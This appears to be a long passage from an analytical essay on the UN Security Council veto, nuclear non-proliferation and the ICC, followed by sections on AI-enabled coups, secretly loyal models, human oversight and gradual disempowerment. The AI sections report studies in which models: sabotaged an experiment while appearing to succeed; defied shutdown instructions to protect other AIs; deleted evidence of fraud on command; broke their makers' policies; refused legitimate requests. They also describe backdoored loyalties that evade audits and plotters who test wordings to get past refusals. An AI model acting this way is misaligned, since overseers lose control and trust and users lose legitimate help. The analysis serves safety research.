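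The veto lets powerful states exempt themselves from rules they help enforce on others. Russia and China used it here to protect a partner. The United States, which had bombed Iran, could have used it to stop the Council from condemning the bombing.

### What a permanent member can block

Under Article 27 of the Charter, a Council decision needs nine votes. On non-procedural matters, any permanent member can also block a decision by voting against it, but not by abstaining. This veto covers much more than war and sanctions, including the choice of Secretary-General. In the November straw poll that went badly for the IAEA's Rafael Grossi, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led with eleven favourable votes, two more than the required nine, but two permanent members opposed her, according to leaked results in Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026).

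Article 27 also requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on how to settle it peacefully. Members often obeyed this rule at first. *Living with the Veto* (2026), by the research organisation Security Council Report, cites eight cases of compliance between 1946 and 1951, and 16 breaches between 1952 and 1990. Compliance has been very rare since 1960, when Argentina sat out a vote on its complaint that Israel had taken the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann from Argentine territory.

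Russia vetoed a draft about its planned referendum in Crimea in 2014 and two about its invasion of Ukraine in 2022. No Council member invoked the abstention rule in 2014. Security Council Report suggests that the other permanent members may have feared losing their own votes in future disputes. If so, they acted like the guards in Hurwicz's circle, who can overlook a theft because they have something to hide themselves.

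Even if every member obeyed the rule strictly, it would leave a large gap because it does not cover sanctions or the use of force. A permanent member accused of aggression may therefore vote on whether the Council should punish it. The Charter also does not define a "party to a dispute". In March 2026, Liechtenstein and 13 other states circulated a draft General Assembly resolution to define the term, according to Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2026). The Assembly cannot force the Council to apply any definition it adopts.

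Under Article 108, an amendment to the UN Charter needs a two-thirds vote of the General Assembly and ratification by two-thirds of all member states, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Any permanent member can therefore block a limit on its own veto. The five have ratified amendments, including the one that enlarged the Council from eleven members to fifteen in 1965, but that one left their vetoes intact.

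### Measuring the inequality

In 1954, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik published a measure of voting power now called the Shapley–Shubik index. Applied to the Council, it assumes that members join a coalition in favour of a proposal one at a time, in random order. A member's score is its chance of being the one whose arrival gives the coalition enough support to pass the proposal.

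An elected member is decisive only if it arrives ninth and the eight members before it include all five permanent ones. It has a 1 in 15 chance of arriving ninth. The eight earlier arrivals could be any of 3,003 different groups, and 84 of those groups contain all five permanent members. The elected member's score is therefore

1/15 × 84/3,003 ≈ 0.0019,

or about 0.19 per cent. The ten elected members have about 1.9 per cent of the voting power between them. The five permanent members share the rest equally, which gives each about 19.6 per cent, or 105 times as much as an elected member. The enlargement of 1965 hardly changed this. In the old Council of eleven, where a decision needed seven votes, the same method gives each permanent member 19.7 per cent.

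The index does not account for alliances and counts a permanent member's abstention as a veto, so it probably understates the power of elected members. Any seven of them can defeat a proposal by abstaining, because that leaves only eight possible votes and a proposal needs nine. They still cannot pass a proposal if a permanent member vetoes it.

### Eighty years of vetoes

By the end of 2025, permanent members had cast 320 vetoes on 264 drafts and amendments, according to Security Council Report. The Soviet Union and Russia account for 155, the United States for 94, Britain for 30, China for 21 and France for 18. (The records do not formally attribute the other two.) In the early decades the Soviet Union often vetoed applications for UN membership because it thought the Assembly was already too friendly to the West. The United States cast its first veto in 1970 and has since cast more than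 any other member, most often to protect Israel. Britain and France last used theirs in December 1989, joining the United States to block criticism of its invasion of Panama.

Vetoes became rare after the Cold War and then increased. Permanent members cast 36 between 1990 and 2014, or about 1.4 a year, and 47 in the following decade, or 4.7 a year. In 2024 they blocked seven drafts, the most since 1986, including ones on Gaza, Sudan and weapons in space. In 2025 the United States vetoed two drafts on Gaza, and Russia vetoed two amendments to a resolution on Ukraine, one of which would have reaffirmed Ukraine's territorial integrity.

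Vetoes stopped at least three more drafts in 2026. Russia and China blocked one on shipping near the Strait of Hormuz in April and the draft on the Iran panel in September. On 30 October Russia vetoed an American draft that supported Moroccan sovereignty over Western Sahara and would have closed the UN peacekeeping mission there in April 2027. Russia then proposed a one-year extension, but its draft got three votes in favour, one against and eleven abstentions (Lederer 2026, *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*). The mission's mandate expired the next day, after 35 years.

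A veto thus favours whatever happens if the Council does nothing. It can preserve a measure with no end date, such as the terrorism sanctions, but it can also end a mission or a panel of monitors that needs regular renewal. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the experts who monitored sanctions on North Korea. They had been investigating reports that North Korea was supplying weapons to Russia. Open-ended mandates would protect monitors from such vetoes, but a single permanent member could then keep a useless mission running indefinitely.

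These counts also leave out the drafts that states abandoned or weakened because they expected a veto. Governments rarely put veto threats in writing, so nobody knows how many there have been.

### Would the great powers have walked out?

At the San Francisco conference of 1945, many smaller states objected that the veto violated the equality of nations. The great powers replied that they could not accept a duty to act on decisions they had opposed. Tom Connally, an American senator and delegate, told the objectors they could go home and say they had defeated the veto, but they could also say they had torn up the Charter. He then tore up his copy of the draft.

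This may have been partly a bluff, but the smaller states had good reason not to test it. The United States had stayed out of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, and the League had struggled without it. But this example is weaker support for the veto than it looks. The League's Council normally required unanimity, so the United States would have had a veto there too, and the Senate still refused to join. A veto was therefore probably necessary to bring the great powers into the UN, but it did not guarantee that they would join.

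The veto's defenders also argue that a Council without one might approve action that leads to war with a great power. The Korean War comes closest to testing this argument. The Soviet Union was boycotting the Council in June 1950, so it cast no veto when the Council recommended that states help South Korea repel an invasion from the North. By the end of the year, soldiers under the UN flag were fighting the Chinese army, and Soviet pilots soon joined the war in secret. The intervention saved South Korea, but it showed how a majority vote could lead to fighting between nuclear powers and their allies.

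Even a small increase in that danger could outweigh a lot of good. If a nuclear war would kill a billion people, raising its annual probability by one-hundredth of a percentage point would cost

1,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100,000

lives a year on average, which is roughly comparable to the number of people who die in battle worldwide in a bad year. But abolishing the veto would not by itself send anyone to fight Russia or the United States, because governments would still decide whether to supply troops. Those willing to take that risk could already fight in defence of an ally without the Council's permission.

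The argument that the veto prevents a world war also justifies only a much narrower veto than the one the great powers obtained. United Nations University's *The Veto Initiative* (2024, since updated) lists 20 occasions between May 2022 and August 2026 on which permanent members used the veto. None of the blocked texts would have imposed sanctions on a permanent member or authorised force against one. Several dealt with humanitarian aid or ceasefires. The veto itself partly explains the lack of resolutions against permanent members, since few governments bother to draft one that is certain to fail. But that doesn't explain why permanent members need the power to stop aid convoys into Syria in order to prevent a world war.

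Russia offers a different defence of the veto, arguing that it forces members to compromise. In March 2024 Russia and China vetoed an American draft on Gaza, and three days later the Council adopted a text from its elected members that demanded an immediate ceasefire for Ramadan. *Statement by Deputy Permanent Representative Anna Evstigneeva at a UNGA Meeting* cites this as proof that a veto can produce a better decision. The veto did so in this case, but only because the United States abstained on the second text instead of vetoing it.

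### Two classes of nuclear state

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, a country that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1 January 1967 counts as a nuclear-weapon state and may keep its weapons for the time being. The five countries that qualify are the five that now hold permanent seats on the UN Security Council. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear material, while the five choose which of their civilian sites to offer for inspection.

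In return, Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, mainly because the United States and Russia retired old ones. But all five states are modernising their arsenals, and the treaty sets no deadline for giving them up.

The treaty's other members used to have some leverage because it would expire after 25 years unless they extended it. By extending it indefinitely in 1995, they gave up the chance to make another renewal depend on progress towards disarmament. They also cannot easily amend it, since any amendment needs the approval of all five nuclear-weapon states, which have the same veto over amendments to the UN Charter under Article 108.

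India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because it considered the division between nuclear and non-nuclear members unjust. But an equal rule might have been impossible to negotiate. The Soviet Union had already rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority with no veto over punishments. John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade or so. Only nine have them today, and the treaty is probably part of the reason. The unequal rule becomes harder to defend when one of the five permitted nuclear powers bombs another member's inspected nuclear sites, as the United States did in Iran.

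### Exemptions from the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and similar offences. The United States, Russia and China have not joined it, but as permanent members of the Security Council they help decide whether the Council refers a case to the court. In 2011 all three voted to refer Libya, another non-member. The same resolution barred the ICC from trying citizens of other non-member states for acts in Council-authorised operations there. In 2014 Russia and China vetoed a referral of Syria.

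In June 2002, the day before the International Criminal Court's founding treaty took effect, the United States vetoed the renewal of a UN mission in Bosnia. It wanted immunity for peacekeepers from countries outside the court, and other missions would soon need renewal. Two weeks later the Security Council adopted Resolution 1422, which asked the court not to investigate or prosecute such peacekeepers for twelve months. The Council renewed the request in 2003. By June 2004 photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq had shocked other governments, and the United States stopped seeking a second renewal because it could not get the nine votes it needed.

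That defeat depended on the one-year limit, because the United States could have vetoed the repeal of an open-ended exemption.

The United States has since put direct pressure on the International Criminal Court. In November 2024 the court's judges issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, over the war in Gaza. In February 2025 President Trump declared a national emergency over the court's actions and authorised sanctions under the 1977 law on foreign assets, which presidents usually use against terrorists and hostile governments. By the end of the year he had sanctioned eleven of the court's judges and prosecutors. One of them, the French judge Nicolas Guillou, told Le Monde that American companies including Amazon and PayPal had closed his accounts.

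The United States objects that the International Criminal Court should not try citizens of a country that never accepted its authority. Neither the United States nor Israel has joined the court. But states routinely try foreigners for crimes committed on their own territory, and the court's members have delegated that power to it. President Biden called the court's 2023 warrant for Vladimir Putin justified, although Russia has not joined either. Russia tried to use Interpol against the court's judges. Both the American and Russian governments have rejected the court's authority over their own side, and they and China can prevent the UN Security Council from defending it.

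### Restraint and ways around the veto

In 2015 France and Mexico proposed that the permanent members voluntarily refrain from vetoes in cases of mass atrocity. By 2026 the proposal had 107 supporters, but France was still the only permanent member among them. A broader code of conduct is supported by 130 member states, including Britain and France. Neither has cast a veto since 1989, so the promise requires little change from them. Governments would also disagree about what counts as an atrocity. France has suggested letting the Secretary-General raise cases, perhaps at the request of 50 states.

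Malaysia wants a veto to require the support of at least two permanent and three elected members, and then a majority in the Assembly, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Delegates Demand Overhaul of Security Council Veto* (2025). Requiring two permanent members would make a large difference even without the other conditions. Under that requirement alone, each permanent member would have 16.8 per cent of the power by the Shapley–Shubik method and each elected member 1.6 per cent, a ratio of about 11 to 1. Only one permanent member cast a veto on 17 of the 22 occasions when the veto was used between May 2022 and October 2026, counting the Iran and Western Sahara votes. However, pairs of governments might start trading vetoes, and any of the five permanent members could reject the reform under Article 108.

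The Council can also write a resolution so that a veto restores sanctions instead of blocking them. When it lifted most sanctions on Iran after the 2015 nuclear deal, it provided that they would return 30 days after a complaint unless it voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in 2025, and Russia and China could not veto the sanctions' return because it required no vote. But the panel of experts that monitored the sanctions still needed a vote a year later, and Russia and China vetoed it. Russia also argued that the resolution containing the snapback had expired in October 2025, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

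The General Assembly can take up a conflict when a veto blocks the Security Council. It adopted a procedure for this, called Uniting for Peace, in 1950, after the Soviet Union returned to the Council and began vetoing action on Korea. Any nine Council members can now send a deadlocked matter to an emergency session of the Assembly, because the vote is procedural and can't be vetoed. The Assembly can recommend measures, including force, by a two-thirds majority, but it cannot order them.

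The UN General Assembly's greatest success in getting around a veto came in 1956, after Britain and France attacked Egypt to regain control of the Suez Canal and vetoed Security Council calls for a ceasefire. The Assembly demanded a ceasefire and created the UN's first armed peacekeeping force. Britain and France withdrew within weeks, but the United States had also put heavy financial pressure on Britain. In 2022 the Assembly deplored Russia's invasion of Ukraine and recommended a register of war damage, which the Council of Europe later set up. Russia faced no comparable pressure and continued the war.

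### Debating each veto

In April 2022 the Assembly adopted Resolution 76/262, the "veto initiative" led by Liechtenstein. Within ten working days of a veto, the Assembly must debate the situation unless it is already holding an emergency session on it. The permanent member that cast the veto goes near the top of the speakers' list. It does not have to explain its veto, but by early 2026 every member that had cast one since the resolution had chosen to speak.

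United Nations University counts 14 such debates up to August 2026, none of which produced a resolution. Two more followed the autumn vetoes on Iran and Western Sahara. In November 2025 Russia's deputy ambassador, Evstigneeva, called the practice a failure. She said that permanent members had used the veto 17 times since the resolution that established the debates, almost three times as often as in an equal period before, and that the meetings had cost about $1 million and had no practical effect.

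Her comparison is wrong because it covers unequal periods, more than three and a half years after the resolution and less than two and a half before it. On her own figures, the rate nearly doubled, from about 2.5 vetoes a year to 4.7. She also counted two vetoes in 2025, both American, and left out Russia's two against the Ukraine amendments. The increase does not show that the debates failed, since the wars in Ukraine and Gaza would probably have caused more vetoes anyway.

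She is right, however, that the debates show no sign of deterring anyone. A permanent member willing to block a ceasefire in front of the world's press will not be deterred by having to give another speech ten days later. But the debates have given smaller states a regular chance to reply, and they may have helped the Council's ten elected members act together. The ten delivered their first joint statement to the Assembly in March 2024, after an American veto on Gaza. The Assembly's president now also summarises the debates, and since 2025 the Assembly has asked for these summaries to include recommendations for action.

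The Assembly could use the debates to replace some of the work that a veto ends. *Beyond the Veto* (Gaston, 2026) argues that the Assembly could preserve important work of the Western Sahara mission under its own authority. The Assembly set a precedent in 2016, when it created a body to collect evidence of crimes in Syria while the Council was deadlocked. Supporters of a vetoed mission could bring a draft and a budget to the debate and ask for a vote. They would still need the consent of the governments where the mission would operate, because the Assembly cannot make Morocco admit observers.

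## Seizing power when the enforcers are machines

The Security Council borrows its soldiers from member states, and even a dictator needs police officers and clerks. All these people can refuse an order. In October 1973 President Nixon told his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. The next official in line carried out the order, but the public outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, and he left office within a year.

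Refusing orders doesn't always work. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. He went to prison, and other officers took the army into the city. But a ruler cannot be sure how many people will refuse, and that doubt can stop him, as it stopped the plotters in Moscow in 1991.

AI systems that replaced soldiers and officials could remove the doubt. Suppose a plot needs ten commanders, and each will independently obey with a probability of 90 per cent. The chance that all ten obey is

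0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 per cent.

Now suppose that ten copies of one AI system replace them, and that the system has a 90 per cent chance of obeying such an order. The copies will probably all do the same thing, so the plot's chance of success rises to nearly 90 per cent.

A system that reliably refused to help seize power would be a better check than human commanders, because every copy would refuse. But a plotter with private access to the system could test different wordings of an order beforehand, without the risk of arrest that a general takes when he sounds out his colleagues. If each wording had an independent 1 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one of 100 would work is about 63 per cent.

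### Replacing people who might refuse

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways one person or a small group could use AI to seize a state. The AI systems it considers would outperform the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking.

The most direct way to seize power is for the head of an institution to replace its staff with AI systems that obey him. The systems must be able to do the work of soldiers or officials, be widely deployed, and have instructions that put his orders above the law. Nobody has to intend a coup when writing those instructions. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army facing a rival power hurriedly buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. When the two conflict, the robots sometimes follow the head of state.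 He would not need to automate the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when nobody else intervened.

People have the best chance of preventing such a seizure of power before the machines are deployed. Legislators can refuse to pay for the robots, testers can give them unlawful orders to see whether they obey, and officers can object to fielding them. Once machines do people's work, a strike by those people would achieve little. Forethought also suggests an off switch that doesn't depend on the AI's own judgment, and perhaps a ban on autonomous weapons firing at a country's own citizens.

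Governments and suppliers are already arguing over who sets the conditions for military use of AI. In February 2026 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic to accept "all lawful use" of its AI by the military or be designated a supply chain risk, according to *Pentagon-Anthropic Clash Reaches Inflection Point* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had drawn red lines around mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Hall reports in *The Dictatorship Eval* that Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

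Hegseth had a point, since nobody elected Amodei. But "all lawful use" protects citizens only if someone independent judges what is lawful, because the leader of a coup would insist that his orders were legal.

Armies also have an ordinary reason to want fewer refusals, because soldiers have little use for a system that won't discuss weapons. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) treats refusals as a defect to remove. Training a model to stop refusing such requests might also remove its refusals of unlawful orders.

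### What current systems refuse

In experiments, AI models have responded very unevenly to improper orders. Rivasseau (2026), in *I must delete the evidence*, had 16 AI models monitor messages at a fictional company, with instructions to obey the chief executive and protect profits. The messages showed that an employee had found evidence of fraud, gone to meet the chief executive in the basement, and then called for help because he was bleeding. The chief executive asked the model to delete the employee's messages.

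Each model completed ten runs, and the models deleted evidence in 105 of the 160 runs. In 85 of those, they reasoned explicitly about the fraud or violence and complied anyway. Seven models complied every time and four never did. One of the four, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, tried to get help for the employee in all ten runs.

This was a single scenario, the models may have realised that it was a test, and developers have since released newer ones. But the wide differences between the models suggest that whether a model refuses depends heavily on how its developer trained it, so a ruler who wanted obedience could compare models and choose one that complies.

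Hall tested five AI models in March 2026 on 138 scenarios based on authoritarian methods. The Claude and ChatGPT models resisted every direct request, while Grok complied with half and DeepSeek with nearly 80 per cent. When asked for a routine code change that plainly served an authoritarian project, all five almost always complied. Refusal by the model is therefore a weak check on authoritarian work that looks like ordinary maintenance.

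Models seem more cautious when more people stand to lose. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau et al., 2026) found that 24 models refused 23.6 per cent of requests to gain power by taking it from someone else. They refused 13.8 per cent of these requests when an individual would lose power and 41.3 per cent when a society would. Many of the requests they did not refuse may be innocent, since competing for a colleague's job also takes power from someone. These figures therefore do not measure how often the models would help with a coup.

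Burton's *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* describes research in which lower-status AI agents were more likely than higher-status ones to comply with harmful requests. If that holds in an automated chain of command, the agents carrying out orders could be the least likely to object.

A useful enforcer also has to refuse the right people. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison and Manuali, 2026) found that models refused 75.4 per cent of requests to get around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, or to which an exception was justified. The models often recognised the problem with the rule and still declined to help. After a successful coup the usurper writes the rules, so models like these might refuse to help his opponents.

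Some models have resisted in ways nobody should want from an armed machine. Anthropic found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered an experiment it objected to and let the run appear successful. *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes other tests in which models defied instructions so that other AI systems would not be shut down. Nixon knew at once that Richardson had refused, but a commander whose robots pretended to obey would not know what his force was doing, and neither would anyone overseeing him.

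### Secret loyalties

An AI system can also serve someone outside the official chain of command. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a secretly loyal model as one that someone has deliberately made to advance a particular actor's interests without telling the people who use or check it. In July 2025, Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended. If so, it was not a secret loyalty, but a real one might look similar from outside.

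To use this method for a coup, someone must plant the loyalty in a model during development, the model must act on it as intended, and testers must miss it. The model must then reach an army or government, or help build the systems that do. Forethought considers a company's chief executive the most likely culprit, because he could order an obedient AI workforce to plant the loyalty without any employee knowing. Each generation of models could then pass the loyalty to the next. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* says such attacks become potentially catastrophic when AI matches human experts at AI research.

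AI already does much of the relevant work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people review about 50 of them. People still set the overall direction and decide which models to train and release, so they could still stop a suspicious project if they noticed it.

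Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested how easily outsiders might notice a model's secret loyalty. They trained three sizes of an openly available model to encourage extreme, harmful acts that would help a particular politician, but only when a user already held certain extreme views. The models did this in about 70 per cent of test conversations that met the condition. They did it in at most 2.5 per cent of similar conversations that did not, and in at most 1 per cent of conversations about a different politician.

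The researchers then tried to expose the loyalty with five questioning techniques, collecting 30 answers per technique for each model and each level of knowledge about the loyalty. Even when they knew what activated the behaviour, they detected nothing until they knew which politician the model favoured. The best technique then exposed the loyalty in 17 per cent of answers from one model and less from the others.

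Checking the training data worked better. When 1/8 of the data was harmful, another AI model gave its highest concern rating to seven items in a sample of 100, five of which were harmful. When 1/32 was harmful, it gave that rating to three items, one of which was harmful. These samples are small, but one suspicious item can be enough to start an investigation. However, an attacker might use data that looks innocent.

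These results are a poor guide to how well a loyalty would work in a coup, because the planted behaviour was narrow and became less reliable in unfamiliar conversations. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) judge in *AI Integrity* that current models lack the intelligence, agency and situational awareness to scheme persistently on someone's behalf. Banerjee writes in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* that training can produce unintended behaviour, which makes a loyalty hard to instil reliably. A plotter would also have to rely on the system without being able to test it openly.

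### Exclusive access to powerful AI

A plotter might not need any AI inside the army if he alone could use far better AI than everyone else. Forethought suggests that he could take over the army's autonomous weapons by hacking, build his own in secret, or get superhuman advice on winning elections and dismantling legal checks. This requires one project to have a large lead over its rivals, very few people in it to have full access, and outsiders to be unaware of its capabilities or unable to match them.

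Each condition gives others a chance to intervene. Employees can report a hidden model, and a law can require companies to disclose what their internal systems can do. Armies can use advanced AI to find and repair flaws in their software before an attacker exploits them. A secret weapons factory would need land, materials and electricity, although robots could replace many of the workers who might report it.

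Forethought proposes sharing access in ways that depend on the capability. It would make help with strategy widely available, give hacking tools first to people who protect critical systems, and put weapons research under several government bodies. In spring 2026 Anthropic did something similar with Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its hacking abilities. It gave selected companies, including Apple and Google, early access so that they could strengthen their defences. This reduced the danger of exclusive access, but Anthropic alone decided who qualified.

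### Who instructs a global guardian's machines?

Suppose the imagined agency that closes dangerous laboratories replaces its armed unit with robots. A company trains the AI that controls them, the governing board approves written rules for its behaviour, the director gives daily orders, and engineers install updates. Any of them might be able to change what the robots do. General Tchiani needed his guards to go along with him to detain Niger's president, but a director who could edit the robots' instructions would not have to persuade anyone.

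The supplier's home government could interfere as well. If the US government can threaten an American company over the terms it sets for the Pentagon, it could also press that company to alter a system used by an international agency. UNSCOM had a similar weakness when it relied on American eavesdropping equipment in Iraq.

The board could require officials from several countries to approve any change to the rules or software. Member states could each keep a digital fingerprint of the approved version, which would reveal later tampering but not a loyalty that was already there. They could also share control of an off switch. Suppose 15 states hold keys, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wanting to misuse its key to protect a laboratory. If one key is enough, the chance of misuse is

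1 − 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 79 per cent.

If the switch needs four keys, the chance falls to about 6 per cent, and any four honest states can still stop a coup. Allies would often act together, so the real improvement would be smaller.

Somebody must also interpret the rules. A robot told to act only against threats to the peace would need a definition of that term, which the United Nations Charter does not provide. Forethought considers training AI to follow the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, but that would give the writers enormous power. Having the AI defer to a committee would let the committee stage a coup, and letting the AI interpret the text itself could leave loopholes. Forethought proposes testing the rules on a huge number of odd and controversial cases before deployment, which would reduce surprises but could not settle every dispute.

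Keeping people in the force would preserve some of the check that human enforcers provide. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that human control was necessary to avoid nuclear war, and suggests that countries might even insist that their adversaries keep humans in charge of weapons. Members of a global agency could likewise require its director to put a different human officer in command of each small group of robots.

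### Rules and rival suppliers

Forethought also wants developers to train AI to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone plant a secret loyalty or get around a company's security. It wants similar limits in contracts with governments. Writing such rules is easier than getting AI to follow them. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* reports that every model tested broke its own maker's policies, in 2 to 79 per cent of runs.

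Forethought recommends that armies buy from several independent suppliers, because any one system may fail. This resembles counterbalancing, except that robots have no jobs to lose under a new regime. Their resistance to a coup would have to come from their training and the people who command them.

Suppose each supplier has a 5 per cent chance of selling secretly disloyal robots. An army with one supplier has a 5 per cent chance that all its robots are disloyal. With three independent suppliers, that chance falls to 0.0125 per cent, but the chance that at least some robots are disloyal rises to 14 per cent. Using three suppliers makes the army safer only if the loyal robots can stop the disloyal ones. The suppliers may not be independent, since all three might use the same company's AI to design their products.

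According to Fudan University, the Pentagon already uses several AI vendors, mainly to avoid depending on one. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* advises governments to also get their testing tools from a different source than their AI, because a compromised supplier could compromise the test too.

### Would rivals prevent it?

AI advances usually spread quickly, which makes it less likely that one group could keep exclusive access for long. But a short lead could matter more if AI speeds up AI research. If a rival is six months behind and progress becomes five times as fast, the gap equals two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Wide access also does little to prevent a president from filling the government with obedient AI, because he could use the same systems everyone else has.

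Rivals might still fight back, as the frontier army did after Didius Julianus bought the Roman throne. Other companies, loyal military units and foreign governments could obstruct a modern usurper if they found out in time. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and plotters hack it to tell them that the coup already has the army's support. This would serve the same purpose as Singh's radio broadcast, and it might be more convincing because each officer would hear it from a trusted source.

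Fear of a coup can lead a government to concentrate power. To stop a chief executive from seizing the state, it might take over every leading AI company, which would give the president the same exclusive access to advanced AI that it feared the executive would have. Forethought accepts that a single national project could improve security and reduce reckless competition, but advises against one unless other dangers make it necessary. Even then, it wants the legislature, the courts and ideally allied countries to oversee the project.

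Companies could make the same kind of argument for AI that refuses a government's orders. Hall takes seriously the objection that this would let private firms overrule elected officials. Disclosure rules and shared control of weapons are harder to abuse this way, because they limit the people in charge without giving anyone else sole command.

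## Human oversight of AI systems that people cannot audit

A law can require a human officer to approve everything a security body's AI proposes. To do that job, the officer needs enough time, an understanding of what the system is doing, and evidence from a source other than the system.

An American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A British inquiry found that their training had not focused on spotting false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had little outside information.

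In September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov also had only minutes to respond when a satellite warning system indicated five incoming American missiles. But he knew the system was new and thought a real attack would involve many more missiles, and ground radar showed nothing. He correctly reported a false alarm.

Hiring more people gives overseers more time. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI work each week, and reviewing all of them at ten minutes each would take about 417 people working 40 hours a week. Training might help those people understand the records, but they still could not tell what the records left out.

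### Automation bias and false reassurance

People tend to defer to automated advice, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. They may overlook a problem because the system raised no alert, or follow bad advice despite evidence against it. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues gave some volunteers a mostly reliable computer aid for a simulated flying task. They did worse than volunteers without the aid, and sometimes followed the aid's advice when fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

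*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for such oversight. Some restrict only decisions made "solely" by a machine, so an agency can avoid the restriction by having someone rubber-stamp the machine's decisions. Others tell officials to use their discretion, or require "meaningful" oversight without defining it.

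The studies Green reviewed suggest that people are poor at deciding when to trust an algorithm. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode advice to release defendants, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same risk score. Explaining an algorithm's advice sometimes made people trust it more when it was wrong, and training reduced automation bias but didn't eliminate it.

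An official who reversed one in ten of an AI system's yes-or-no decisions at random would show the frequent disagreement that some guidelines treat as a sign of real oversight. If the system got 95 per cent of its decisions right, those reversals would lower accuracy to 86 per cent.

Green's second criticism is that human oversight provides cover for bad systems. Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a faulty facial recognition match. The system's suppliers blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible, because they chose to use the system. The director of an AI-run security body could shift blame in the same way by pointing out that a human officer had approved every raid.

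Some of the evidence is more encouraging. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and people tend to do better when they make a preliminary decision before seeing the machine's. A security body could easily require its officers to do that. Most of this research is about risk scores and similar tools, not AI agents that carry out long tasks. Agents are probably harder to oversee, since there is much more to check.

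Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, show evidence that people can oversee it, and get public approval. This puts the responsibility on the people who choose the system. It works only if early tests show how the system will behave later and the public can reject it.

### When institutions no longer need people

The public could lose that power without anyone seizing it. Jan Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment in *Position* (2025). Because governments need people to pay taxes, fight and do office work, they have a reason to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and content. If AI did this work more cheaply, competition would push governments and companies to replace people with it. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. It could also use AI to influence their culture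 and behaviour, making it harder for them to organise against it.

This could happen without any AI system seeking power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it could happen even if each system followed its designers' intentions, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

States funded mainly by oil are a partial comparison, since their rulers depend less on taxing citizens and many are autocrats. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so a government that loses a financial reason to listen to its citizens does not always stop listening.

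International security institutions depend on governments more than on citizens. A small country that lends inspectors or troops to an institution can withdraw them, and while they serve, they see some of what happens inside. If machines replaced these inspectors and troops, the country would keep its vote on the governing board but lose this leverage, while the countries that supplied the AI and the money would gain influence.

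*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most citizens could lose influence, but asks why presidents and company heads would lose it too. People would still own the companies that AI worked for, and governments could tax any wages that AI earned. If developers had solved alignment, so that AI systems reliably pursued the aims people gave them, leaders could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading. There are few leading states and AI companies, so they might be able to agree to stop. The author guesses that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. A gradual problem would also leave time to respond, and handing decisions to well-aligned AI might improve them.

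Truthful advice would not always be enough, because two rival states could know that an arms race was dangerous and still each refuse to stop first. But the objection is a reason to think it less likely that everyone would lose power. It is less reassuring about a security body, because a body that answered only to a few presidents and company heads would already be captured.

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that these scenarios show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. They include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out the strikes, protests and political conflict that could slow or reverse it. He is probably right that people would resist, though strikes would lose most of their force once machines had replaced the workers.

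### What auditors could establish in 2026

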